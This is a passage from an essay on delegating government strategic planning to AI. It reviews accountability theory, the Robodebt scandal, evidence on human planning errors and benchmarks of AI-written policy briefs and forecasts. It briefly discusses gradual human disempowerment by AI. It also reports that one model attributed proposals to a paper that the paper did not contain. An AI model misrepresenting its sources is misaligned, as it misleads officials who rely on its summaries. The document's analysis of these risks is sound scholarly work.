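Rittel and Webber also wrote that a planner "has no right to be wrong". A scientist can publish a hypothesis that turns out to be false without penalty, but other people have to live with a planner's mistakes. Those people can reasonably expect somebody to explain the decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences.

Political scientists often study this expectation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor, and cannot watch everything the agent does. The usual worry is that the agent will cut corners. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* applies the theory to AI systems, which can cause similar problems without having any motive. Even trained administrators find it hard to work out how a large model reached its result. Biased data, a faulty model or a badly worded objective can also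 make the result differ from what the principal wanted. If the ministry asks for rationing in as few summers as possible, software might concentrate the shortages in one catastrophic summer when most people would have preferred two summers of mild rationing.

Taking the power back may be harder still, because a ministry that has cut its planning staff can no longer plan without the system. It may also depend on the company that supplies the software. The paper calls this "failure by success", because good early results encourage the government to rely on AI more widely.

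The United States may be testing this now. According to Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce. Agencies with fewer experts will find it harder to manage without AI later, though this isn't evidence that AI replaced the experts.

The theory fits strategic planning imperfectly. It assumes a single principal that knows what it wants, but the water ministry serves farmers, households and anglers who want different things. Nobody can tell whether a plan departs from the public's goals until those goals are settled. The theory also applies to civil servants, who can be just as hard to monitor, as Coglianese and Lai would point out.

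### A survey experiment on losing control

The same paper reports an experiment on how people react to AI in government. The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of each description. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did routine work and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a paragraph on one risk: dependence on AI, decisions that people could not fully challenge, or a lack of transparency.

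After each description, participants answered questions about trust in government, the use of AI and their sense of control. For example, they rated the statement "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The table gives the average sense of lost control on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | about 4.5 |
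| AI, benefits and dependence | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and decisions hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and lack of transparency | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. When people also read about any of the risks, trust fell below its level in the human version, and between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

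The large effects are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who has just read that the government may become unable to manage without AI will naturally report that control is slipping away. The human version had no matching paragraph about secretive officials or hopeless appeals, so the experiment can't show whether people object to AI in particular or to any government they can't scrutinise.

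The smaller effect in the benefits-only version is more informative because these people trusted the government more but still felt less in control. This suggests that better performance would not fully make up for feeling less in control. However, the difference was only about a third of a point and concerned routine cases. Feeling in control is also different from having control, since farmers, for example, may feel well represented by a minister who ignores them.

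### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible after a government automates decisions. Robodebt was a simple automated rule for recovering welfare payments, not a planner or a language model.

The government did have a version of the overload problem. Under the older system, computers found about 300,000 mismatches a year between people's tax records and the income they had reported to the welfare agency, but staff could investigate only about 20,000. From 2016 the agency replaced much of this checking with a system that could send 20,000 debt notices a week.

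The system spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and send a bill, even though every report they had made was accurate. People who received such bills had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

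In November 2019 the government accepted in court that this use of averages was unlawful. It later agreed to repay 470,000 debts in full. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. In its 2015 budget, the government had predicted that the scheme would bring in A$1.5 billion. A public inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

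That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), criticised Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister, for misleading Cabinet. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

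The two inquiries do not strictly contradict each other, because a minister can fail without being corrupt. Still, it took almost eleven years from the Cabinet decision to reach that point. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. A separate public service investigation led to fines and demotions but no dismissals.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". But people did more than automation to blur responsibility. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it did not comply with the law, and the department left their advice in draft. Staff can check a bad system only if their superiors listen. An employee, Colleen Taylor, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017, yet the scheme ran for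 more than two years after that.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* warns that AI could be harder to investigate. Robodebt's rule fits in a sentence, yet it took Senate hearings, court cases and a royal commission to establish what had happened. The commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. This would have worked well for an averaging rule, but if the government published the billions of numbers inside a language model, a farmer still could not learn from them why the ministry chose the buy-out.

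Proving that a plan failed is also harder than proving that a debt was false. A welfare recipient with the right payslips could show that the bill was wrong, but a shopkeeper whose town declined after the buy-out has no document showing that the plan was at fault. The ministry can blame the weather or the price of cotton.

### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their governments without a coup or a rebellious machine. Elections and laws help keep governments responsive, but so does their need for workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems do more of this work at lower cost, a government that uses them will have an advantage over one that doesn't, and will lose less when people strike, resign or refuse. Elections might continue, but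 a government with little need for its citizens' cooperation would have weaker reasons to respect the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warned about rulers served by fully obedient bureaucracies. Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to the whole population. In the water plan, data centres might pay far more tax than cotton farms and employ hardly anyone. If the treasury came to depend on that tax, the ministry would be under pressure to give the data centres the water, and the farmers could no longer threaten to withhold anything the state needed.

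However, governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or fight, partly because pensioners vote. Norway has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues, although it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Votes can protect people who have little economic leverage, at least where institutions are already strong.

The argument is also mainly about automating the whole economy. Few people work in planning departments, so handing one ministry's planning to an AI system would barely change how much the state needs its citizens.

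Delegating planning to AI could concentrate power within the government. A minister who wants every district plan to give less weight to farm jobs now has to persuade dozens of planners, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. With a single AI planner, the minister could change one line of its instructions overnight. This danger does not depend on superhuman AI or a forecast about the economy, so it is a more immediate reason for caution.

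### Delegation to expert agencies

Supporters of delegation can reply that legislatures already hand important decisions to people nobody elected. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies lessons from American administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies, to the question of whether AI systems should help design the rules for AI. Much of the argument applies to planning too. Congress and the courts know less than the agencies they oversee, yet they keep some control over them. Congress must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies must consider the whole record of evidence and give their true reasons for a decision, not better ones invented afterwards. Courts can check whether these requirements were met even when they can't judge the science.

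A parliament could impose similar conditions on an AI water planner. It could set the planner's aims and forbid certain measures, such as cutting off a town's supply. The ministry could publish the draft and require the system to respond to comments from farmers and households and to record its reasons for each choice. The comparison is therefore a reply to anyone who thinks that elected politicians must make every planning decision themselves.

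It is a weaker defence of letting the system decide the plan and carry it out. Congress can summon an agency's staff, who have careers and reputations to lose. The ministry can switch off a planning system, but that punishes nobody. Caputo himself suggests that an accountable person may still need to approve some of the technical thresholds an AI system proposes, and that governments might rule out delegating certain matters.

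American courts have also become less willing to trust expert agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In June 2026 it ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo sees these rulings as an attempt to return power to institutions the public can understand and identify. He accepts that government has become too complicated to follow, but thinks the court's remedy makes government less capable. A court that distrusts independent human experts is unlikely to accept an independent AI system, though other countries may allow experts more or less independence.

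### Recorded reasons and responsible people

AI might at least make decisions easier to explain. A ministry can save the model version, the instructions, the documents and every draft. It can also run the system again with one detail changed, which it can't do with a cabinet meeting. Suppose a proposed reservoir drops from first to third in the system's ranking when officials change its listed location from the minister's home district to another. They then have evidence that the location affected the ranking.

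The written reasons may still leave out what produced the answer, as a minister's speech may. Caputo hopes that examining models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually give people more insight than they have into human agencies. He would also require agencies to repeat public procedures when an update changes a system enough to amount to changing the rule it applies. Without this requirement, a supplier's routine update in year three could put the reservoir ahead of the buy-out with no public debate.

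Understanding the reasons for a decision is different from knowing who is responsible for it, a distinction Caputo also draws. Good records could show an auditor how the system arrived at the buy-out, but someone would still have to bear the consequences. A minister could do that by signing the plan, as ministers already do with plans that civil servants write. This is fair to the minister and useful to the public only if the minister has time to understand the plan and a real chance to reject it. How often human reviewers manage this in practice is a separate, empirical question.

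### Whether goals and means can be separated

The most promising compromise is for elected bodies to keep the political choices by setting the goals, and to leave the means to an AI system, which would do the calculations that overwhelm officials. The four water plans show how far this would work.

All four met the ministry's two goals, but one would eliminate 3,000 farm jobs and another would raise the capital's water bills by a quarter. If parliament set only those two goals, the system would decide who bore the burden of meeting them.

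Parliament could set more goals, for example that bills may rise by no more than 15 per cent and that the river must keep at least half its natural summer flow. Both limits sound moderate, but only the buy-out meets them, so Parliament would have voted to eliminate 3,000 farm jobs, perhaps without realising it. If it instead limited the rise in bills to 5 per cent and job losses to 1,000, no plan would meet both limits, and the system would have to relax one or send the question back to Parliament.

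The obvious solution is to let parliament see the results before it fixes the goals. Members who learn that their limits would eliminate 3,000 jobs might accept higher bills. Rittel and Webber would have expected this, since they thought people came to understand a problem by working on solutions. But a parliament that compares the plans and then adjusts its goals is also choosing the means, so the AI system is only providing decision support, which is no higher than step four on the ladder of delegation.

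People also care about the means themselves. A voluntary buy-out and a compulsory one might save the same amount of water, but they are very different for a farmer who is forced to sell.

Governments can still leave many smaller choices to a machine, such as the order in which engineers repair the mains, the daily settings of the sluice gates and which plans to discard because they are worse on every count. People with different priorities would usually make the same choice in these cases. Even these choices can become political. If the repair schedule that saves the most water per dollar leaves the poorest district until last, its residents have a reasonable complaint.

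Parliament could deal with this by requiring the system to refer a choice back whenever the options differ by more than a set limit in who loses out or who waits. The limits might be 100 jobs, or a year's difference in when districts get repairs. Setting them would be a political decision, but parliament could make it openly and in advance, and the ministry could leave most of the routine work to the software.

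## How well officials cope with data, feedback and deadlines

Even if parliament keeps the political choices, somebody has to work out what each plan would do. Supporters of delegation say this analysis is now more than officials can handle and that government plans are worse as a result. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people cope with complicated planning tasks, mostly using students and simulations. Evidence about real plans comes from forecasting records, budgets and construction costs, where it is harder to tell poor analysis from dishonesty.

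### Simulated towns and regions

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner wanted to know how people think when a situation is complicated, unclear and changing quickly. Politicians were the obvious people to study, but they don't much like being observed, as Dörner (1983) explained in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*. Ordinary citizens often believed they could govern far better if given the chance, so Dörner let them try it on a computer.

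In his best-known experiment, each participant ran a fictional small town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. Participants learned that many young people had no jobs, that the transport links were poor and that the swimming pool needed new tiles. They could ask for more information and make any decisions they liked, and a computer calculated the effects on production, housing, unemployment, the town's capital and the residents' satisfaction.

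Some people ran the town quite well and others badly. The best participants set clear priorities, kept to them and backed up each main decision with several supporting ones. Over time they asked fewer but more detailed questions. The worst dropped each problem as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared, or became absorbed in a single detail. In these simulations, some unsuccessful participants threatened to execute factory workers for sabotage when production fell. Others got headaches, missed appointments or tried to delegate their unsolvable problems. Dörner was comparing the very best with the very worst, so most people probably fell in between.

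Training and experience helped little. Funke (1995) reports in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* that two groups of Lohhausen participants found their training helpful but did no better than an untrained group. In another simulation, technical advisers with about ten years' practice in developing countries competed with postgraduates who had just begun their first mission. The advisers made decisions more readily, but they stuck to standard strategies when conditions changed. After twenty simulated years, both groups had let much of the country's population starve. Funke points out that either the advisers had learned little of use in ten years or the simulation did not measure what they had learned.

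Executives did better than students in Moro, a simulation in which players try to improve the lives of a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel. Dörner (1990) describes the comparison, which included 45 executives from large German and Swiss companies. The executives explored the situation more thoroughly, adjusted their decisions more cautiously and got better results on average, according to Funke. They were also about 25 years older than the students, so their advantage may have come from age rather than from managing companies.

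Funke also describes an experiment in which people fought simulated forest fires under time pressure, some in quiet and some with loud noise. The noise did not change how often they succeeded, but it changed their mistakes. Participants stressed by the noise reacted to events more and sent the wrong amount of help more often. Since everyone faced the same time pressure, the experiment is better evidence about stress than about deadlines. The task also resembles managing a flood much more than writing a plan over a year.

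Almost none of this research includes serving officials. The development advisers were probably the closest to them. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) lists 24 kinds of error that people make in such simulations, but leaves to future research whether managers and students make different ones.

### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game is simpler than running a town, so the players' mistakes are easier to see. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

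*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed eleven games in which 44 players, a mix of Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students and business executives, ran a simulated beer supply chain. Customers' orders doubled once and then stayed constant, but the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. When stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then all the beer arrived at once. The average team's costs were ten times as high as those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

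The rule has three parts:

order = expected demand + (desired stock − actual stock) + β × (desired beer on the way − actual beer on the way)

Here β is the share of the beer already on its way that a player takes into account. Suppose a retailer expects to sell eight cases a week, wants 12 in stock and has none. She needs 32 cases on the way to keep up with sales and has already ordered 44, so the extra 12 will cover the shortage. With β at 1, she counts all 12 and orders 8 + 12 − 12 = 8 cases. With the average player's β of 0.34, she counts only about four of them and orders 8 + 12 − 4, or about 16 cases. About eight of those duplicate beer she has already ordered, and she may make the same mistake next week.

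The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman found the best settings for the rule by testing many on the same game, while the players had to decide without knowing what customers would do. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, found that orders still swung more widely further up the chain when everyone knew the pattern of demand in advance, so uncertainty about customers cannot be the whole explanation.

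Most of Sterman's players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves. A water ministry could make the same mistake. Suppose it approves mains repairs in year two and a buy-out of pumping rights in year three, and both take four years to have much effect. In year five the aquifer is still falling, so the minister orders a desalination plant as well. By year nine the country may have far more water than it needs and an expensive plant standing idle.

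### Misjudging accumulation and growth

People make mistakes even when they have only one quantity to think about, without the delays and multiple players of the beer game. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. 96 per cent of the students could say when the most people entered, and 95 per cent when the most left. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

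Finding the minute when the store was fullest takes no arithmetic. The store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the lines for entries and exits cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most.

An official who makes this kind of mistake could badly misread the state of an aquifer. If rain adds 100 million cubic metres a year and farmers pump out 150 million, the aquifer loses 50 million. If the ministry cuts pumping to 120 million, the aquifer still loses 20 million a year. An official who expects the water level to follow the pumping figures will think the aquifer is recovering, when the level is still falling, though more slowly.

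Cronin and colleagues tested whether the students were overloaded. They shortened the graph from 30 minutes to 12, but a similar group did not do reliably better. They told other students that they could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had every answer right, but only 16 per cent found the fullest minute on the first try. These results weaken the overload argument. The students needed a better understanding of how a total builds up. More processing capacity would not have helped them much, because they had very little to process.

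Clearer wording may supply some of that understanding. Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, gave 277 people in Germany problems of this kind. Most solved them when the researchers described them in words, with no graphs and few or no numbers. A ministry could therefore avoid some of these errors by writing in its briefings that "farmers still take out more water than the rain puts back".

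People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose a disease has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days. Somebody who expects 100 new cases every three days will predict 1,100 infections after 30 days, but there will be 102,400.

| Day | Doubling every three days | Adding 100 every three days |
|---|---|---|
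| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days, when the disease was spreading rapidly (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which made the rise look like a straight line. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar ran a survey that rewarded accuracy and found that people in countries further into the epidemic were more biased (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*), so watching the disease spread had not obviously reduced the bias.

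Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that one of the most influential early studies of how people extrapolate exponential growth has serious flaws, although researchers are citing it more and more. The pandemic studies use their own data, so they don't depend on that early study.

Small changes in presentation can greatly reduce people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues told two groups that cases were doubling every three days and asked for the number 15 days later. One group first had to estimate the number for every third day, and its final figures were 173 per cent higher than those of the group that guessed at once. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, the right answer to a similar question was about 13,000 cases. People told that cases were growing by 9 per cent a day gave a median answer of 5,000, while those told the doubling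 time, about eight days, gave a median answer of 15,000. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked about the benefit of public health measures. Most people greatly underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent, but the median answer was correct when the question was how much time the measures would gain.

A spreadsheet can correctly calculate the growth from 100 cases to 102,400, so officials who misjudge it need a spreadsheet, and there is little reason to replace them with an AI system. The bias toward underestimating such growth matters more when a minister has to decide whether to believe the spreadsheet, because on day three there are only 200 cases and closing the schools looks absurd.

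### Forecasts and attention in real governments

Experts on world affairs don't have an impressive record either. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, some of them in government. Over about two decades, they made more than 80,000 forecasts, such as whether a government would fall or a country's debt would grow. On average, they did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

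Political events are much harder to forecast than groundwater, so we can infer little about hydrologists from the results. But the formulas did better than the experts on the same questions, so the experts could have used what they knew more effectively.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain that an organisation such as a government can work on many problems at once by giving them to separate offices and committees, but its leaders can deal with only a few at a time. A problem may therefore grow for years while the leaders are dealing with others, until a crisis forces them to notice it and they overreact.

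Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in American federal budgets since the 1940s. They found a great many tiny yearly changes in programmes' budgets, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, most changes would be moderate. A water ministry that followed the pattern they found would keep its aquifer budget almost unchanged for eight years, then triple it after the wells failed.

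This is probably the best field evidence that scarce attention affects policy, but Jones and Baumgartner also blame the rules that make decisions hard to reach. Even if every member of Congress noticed a problem on the same day, they would still have to agree on a bill. AI could watch 500 problems at once and warn leaders early about the worst of them, but it could not make a divided legislature vote.

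Legal procedure adds to the load. When American regulators revised the air-quality standard, they wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law calls for a "concise general statement" of why an agency is making a rule. Caputo argues that lawsuits by affected parties have made such procedures more burdensome. The preamble's length is a sign of overload, but it doesn't show that the regulators had trouble understanding the science.

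### Cost overruns and dishonest estimates

Large public projects provide the clearest evidence that government plans often go wrong. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that almost nine in ten cost more than planned. On average, rail projects cost 45 per cent more, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent, and roads 20 per cent. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner say that only 8.5 per cent of some 16,000 large projects of many kinds met both their budgets and their deadlines.

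Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that the best explanation for these overruns is lying. If planners were making honest mistakes, they should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and they should improve with practice. But nearly all the errors made projects look cheaper, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. People who want a railway have a reason to give a low price, because the government is then more likely to approve the project and is unlikely to abandon it half built. If the researchers are right, a supporter of delegation can't use these overruns as proof that the projects were too complicated for the people who planned them.

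The argument is strong but not conclusive, because honest people can also make errors in the same direction. Planners may be optimists, and the way governments choose projects can also cause overruns. Suppose three equally good reservoirs would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million, so that the average estimate is correct. The ministry chooses the reservoir with the lowest estimate and pays 25 per cent more than it expected.

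More computing power could reduce honest errors, but it would not stop people from distorting estimates on purpose. A railway company that wants a low estimate can give an AI system low figures for land and labour, or keep asking until it gets an answer it likes. More computing power would also have done little to help with the Colorado River or Robodebt, where officials had the information they needed and did not act on it.

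Officials can correct low cost estimates without knowing which promoters are lying. They look at how far similar projects went over budget and add that much to the estimate, rather than arguing over the project's details. This method is called reference class forecasting. Guidance for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004 recommended adding 57 per cent to early estimates for rail projects, so that four out of five would stay within budget. The method needs only a list of past projects and simple arithmetic, but somebody has to keep the list up to date because promoters may respond by starting with even lower figures.

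### Groups, models and forecasting teams

Most of these experiments tested individuals working without help, but a real ministry has specialists, computer models and meetings, which make up for some individual limits much better than for others.

Dividing the work lets an organisation read more, but it is less clear whether it leads to better decisions. In studies that Funke reviews, pairs ran a simulated business better than individuals did, but groups of three pupils did no better than pupils working alone. Groups planning against a simulated AIDS epidemic were good at finding information and suggested more measures, but they struggled to agree on a goal and to choose among their ideas. The beer game also divides the work, but badly, because each player looks after one part of the chain and is not allowed to talk to the others, so nobody manages the whole. A ministry can have the same problem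 if its hydrologists, crop experts and accountants each write a chapter of the water plan and nobody checks how the chapters affect one another.

Formal models help most with delays and accumulation, where unaided people are weakest. Sterman's simple ordering rule cut costs by about nine-tenths. When he replaced the players with equations that copied their habits, costs fell by about 5 per cent, because the equations applied those habits more consistently from week to week. But a model helps only if it includes everything that matters, such as whether farmers will drill deeper wells.

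Some of the best evidence supports using forecasting teams. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In randomised comparisons, about an hour of training in probability made forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate, and people working in teams did better than those working alone. The most accurate volunteers improved further when the organisers put them in teams with each other. But the forecasters were not officials with a plan to defend, and most questions had an answer within about a year. The method would suit the ministry's question about next summer's rainfall much better than its question about crop prices in year eight.

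Practice and reflection may help as well. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* reports that people did better at simulated firefighting when three questions prompted them to think about their own decisions. Funke describes an experiment in which people controlled a simulated temperature over 1,200 rounds. Longer delays made them perform worse, and a warning about the delay did not help, but even people with long delays eventually learned to control the temperature. A ministry that writes one water plan a decade cannot get that much practice from its own plans, so its officials would have to learn from simulations or from other countries.

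### Small steps and plans with triggers

Lindblom's "muddling through", in which governments change policy in small steps, is a sensible way to cope with limited foresight. Officials only have to compare a few options close to the existing policy, and a mistake does little damage because the step was small. If a ministry repairs the water mains in one district and leakage doesn't fall, it can try another method in the next.

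Small steps work best when results appear before officials have to take the next one. In the beer game, players checked their stocks every week and corrected their orders, much as Lindblom advised, but the corrections made things worse because the beer took weeks to arrive. Officials also cannot divide or reverse some steps. A half-built reservoir stores no water, and an aquifer that has collapsed from too much pumping may never hold as much water again.

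An adaptive plan deals with some of these problems by setting out in advance what the government will watch and what it will do if conditions change. The best-known example may be Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan to protect London and the Thames estuary from flooding until the end of the century. The agency tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and can bring projects forward or put them off instead of relying on a single forecast of sea level. In 2023, after the first full review of the plan, it moved the deadline for raising many of the defences in London from 2065 to 2050.

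A trigger for action has to allow for the time a remedy takes. Suppose many wells will fail when the water table drops another six metres, and it is dropping by 90 centimetres a year. The wells will fail in about six years and eight months, so if a desalination plant takes six years to build, officials have to order it within eight months. If they waited until the wells failed, the water would arrive six years late.

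Triggers ease the pressure on officials by letting them do the difficult thinking before a crisis, when they have time. Nobody has yet shown that plans with triggers turn out better over several decades than ordinary ones, because even the oldest are too recent. These plans also depend on officials checking the indicators, a kind of follow-up that American agencies have neglected, and on ministers keeping to what they agreed. A minister facing an election in the year a trigger requires pumping cuts will be tempted to order another study of the aquifer instead.

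## How good AI-made forecasts and plans are

Officials misjudge delays, growth and costs in predictable ways, but handing their work to an AI system improves a plan only if the system makes fewer or less serious mistakes. Researchers have tested AI systems on most of the separate tasks that go into a plan, but rarely on a whole plan. The systems are now very good at short-term forecasting but less reliable at writing recommendations. Many of the studies used models that are one to three years old, so current systems would probably score higher.

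### Summaries and drafts

Ponnock's 2023 study is one of the few specifically about government strategic plans. Ponnock divided plan-writing into separate mental tasks and tested the easiest, finding themes for an agency's vision of its future. Ponnock split a large set of GAO audit reports on the US Department of Energy into pages and ran two programs that sort pages into topics. BERTopic uses a language model to compare the pages' meaning, and NMF uses word counts.

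Ponnock then compared the topics with the six parts of the vision in a real plan, published by the department's Office of Legacy Management for 2020 to 2025. Every part had at least six matching topics. Ponnock rated 24 per cent of BERTopic's 33 matches strong, 30 per cent medium and 46 per cent weak. NMF had nine matches, none of them strong.

Even a strong match could be fairly loose. In one part of the vision, the office hoped tribal nations and state and local governments would trust it for being open and collaborative. Ponnock counted this as a strong match with a topic whose top words included "consultation", "tribes" and "tribal". That topic shows that auditors wrote a good deal about consulting tribes, which is useful to know but isn't a goal. BERTopic also produced 347 topics, so some would probably have resembled almost any energy agency's plan.

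The bigger problem is that a plan can resemble an existing one without being good. Suppose the water ministry's last plan included a desalination plant that nobody needed. A system that proposed the same plant would score better on Ponnock's test than one that proposed repairing the mains. Ponnock left the hardest task, recommending what the agency should do, to later research.

Besides finding themes, language models can now write the prose. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, which are short articles for policymakers. The test used 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the results. For writing a complete brief, Grok-3-beta scored 89.6 out of 100, GPT-4o 68.9 and the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B 59.1.

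GPT-4o summarised a paper on removing carbon dioxide from the air but left out the figures that were the paper's main finding. Gemma-3-12B advised governments to "build public support" for cutting fuel subsidies, whereas the human experts had advised starting with the most damaging fuels, especially coal. Qwen3-8B credited a paper on how to pay for carbon removal with several proposals it didn't contain, including public ownership and progressive income taxes. In a national plan, the last mistake would be the most serious, because public ownership is a political choice and a minister who read that brief would think the research supported it.

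Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, came closer to the step Ponnock left out. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They gave language models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked them to write a new one. Five experts with government policymaking experience rated a sample of GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 3.

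The experts scored the answers about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for similarity to the original human recommendation. GPT-4o therefore often suggested something sensible that the human authors had not, which could be useful to a ministry that wants more options. The experts thought an agency could put about 60 per cent of GPT-4o's recommendations into practice.

The 60 per cent figure is hard to judge because the experts did not rate the human recommendations in the same way. People had also done part of the job in advance by cutting each report from thousands of words to a few hundred, and deciding what matters is a large part of the analysis in a water plan. The experts could judge only the text of the recommendations, since no agency had tried them out.

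An Australian state government has used language models to write scenarios of the future for real planning work. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a promotional summary from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that the pilot cut staff hours by 60 to 70 per cent and costs by about 60 per cent. The team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. These savings are much larger than the 10 to 15 per cent that foresight specialists typically reported in the World Economic Forum and OECD survey.

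These gains, however, are savings of time and money. Eight scenarios are better than four only if the extra ones include something the government would otherwise have missed, and the summary does not measure that. Picavet, Maroni and colleagues concluded in their research article on the pilot, *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, that human experts still had to validate and oversee the work.

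### Forecasts against the best human forecasters

AI systems have improved much more clearly at forecasting. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of ten "Pros", people it selects for their excellent records. In spring 2026 the two sides forecast the same 99 questions about events between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

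Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions, and compares them with the Pros' combined forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each contest so far. The last column shows what each average would mean if the Pros had given the true outcome a 60 per cent chance.

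| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The gap in summer 2026 was so small that luck could easily explain it. Four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot, but Pros held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots use language models from the large AI companies. In a survey about their spring systems, ten of the leading bot makers all said they had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version.

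In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also took second and fifth place.

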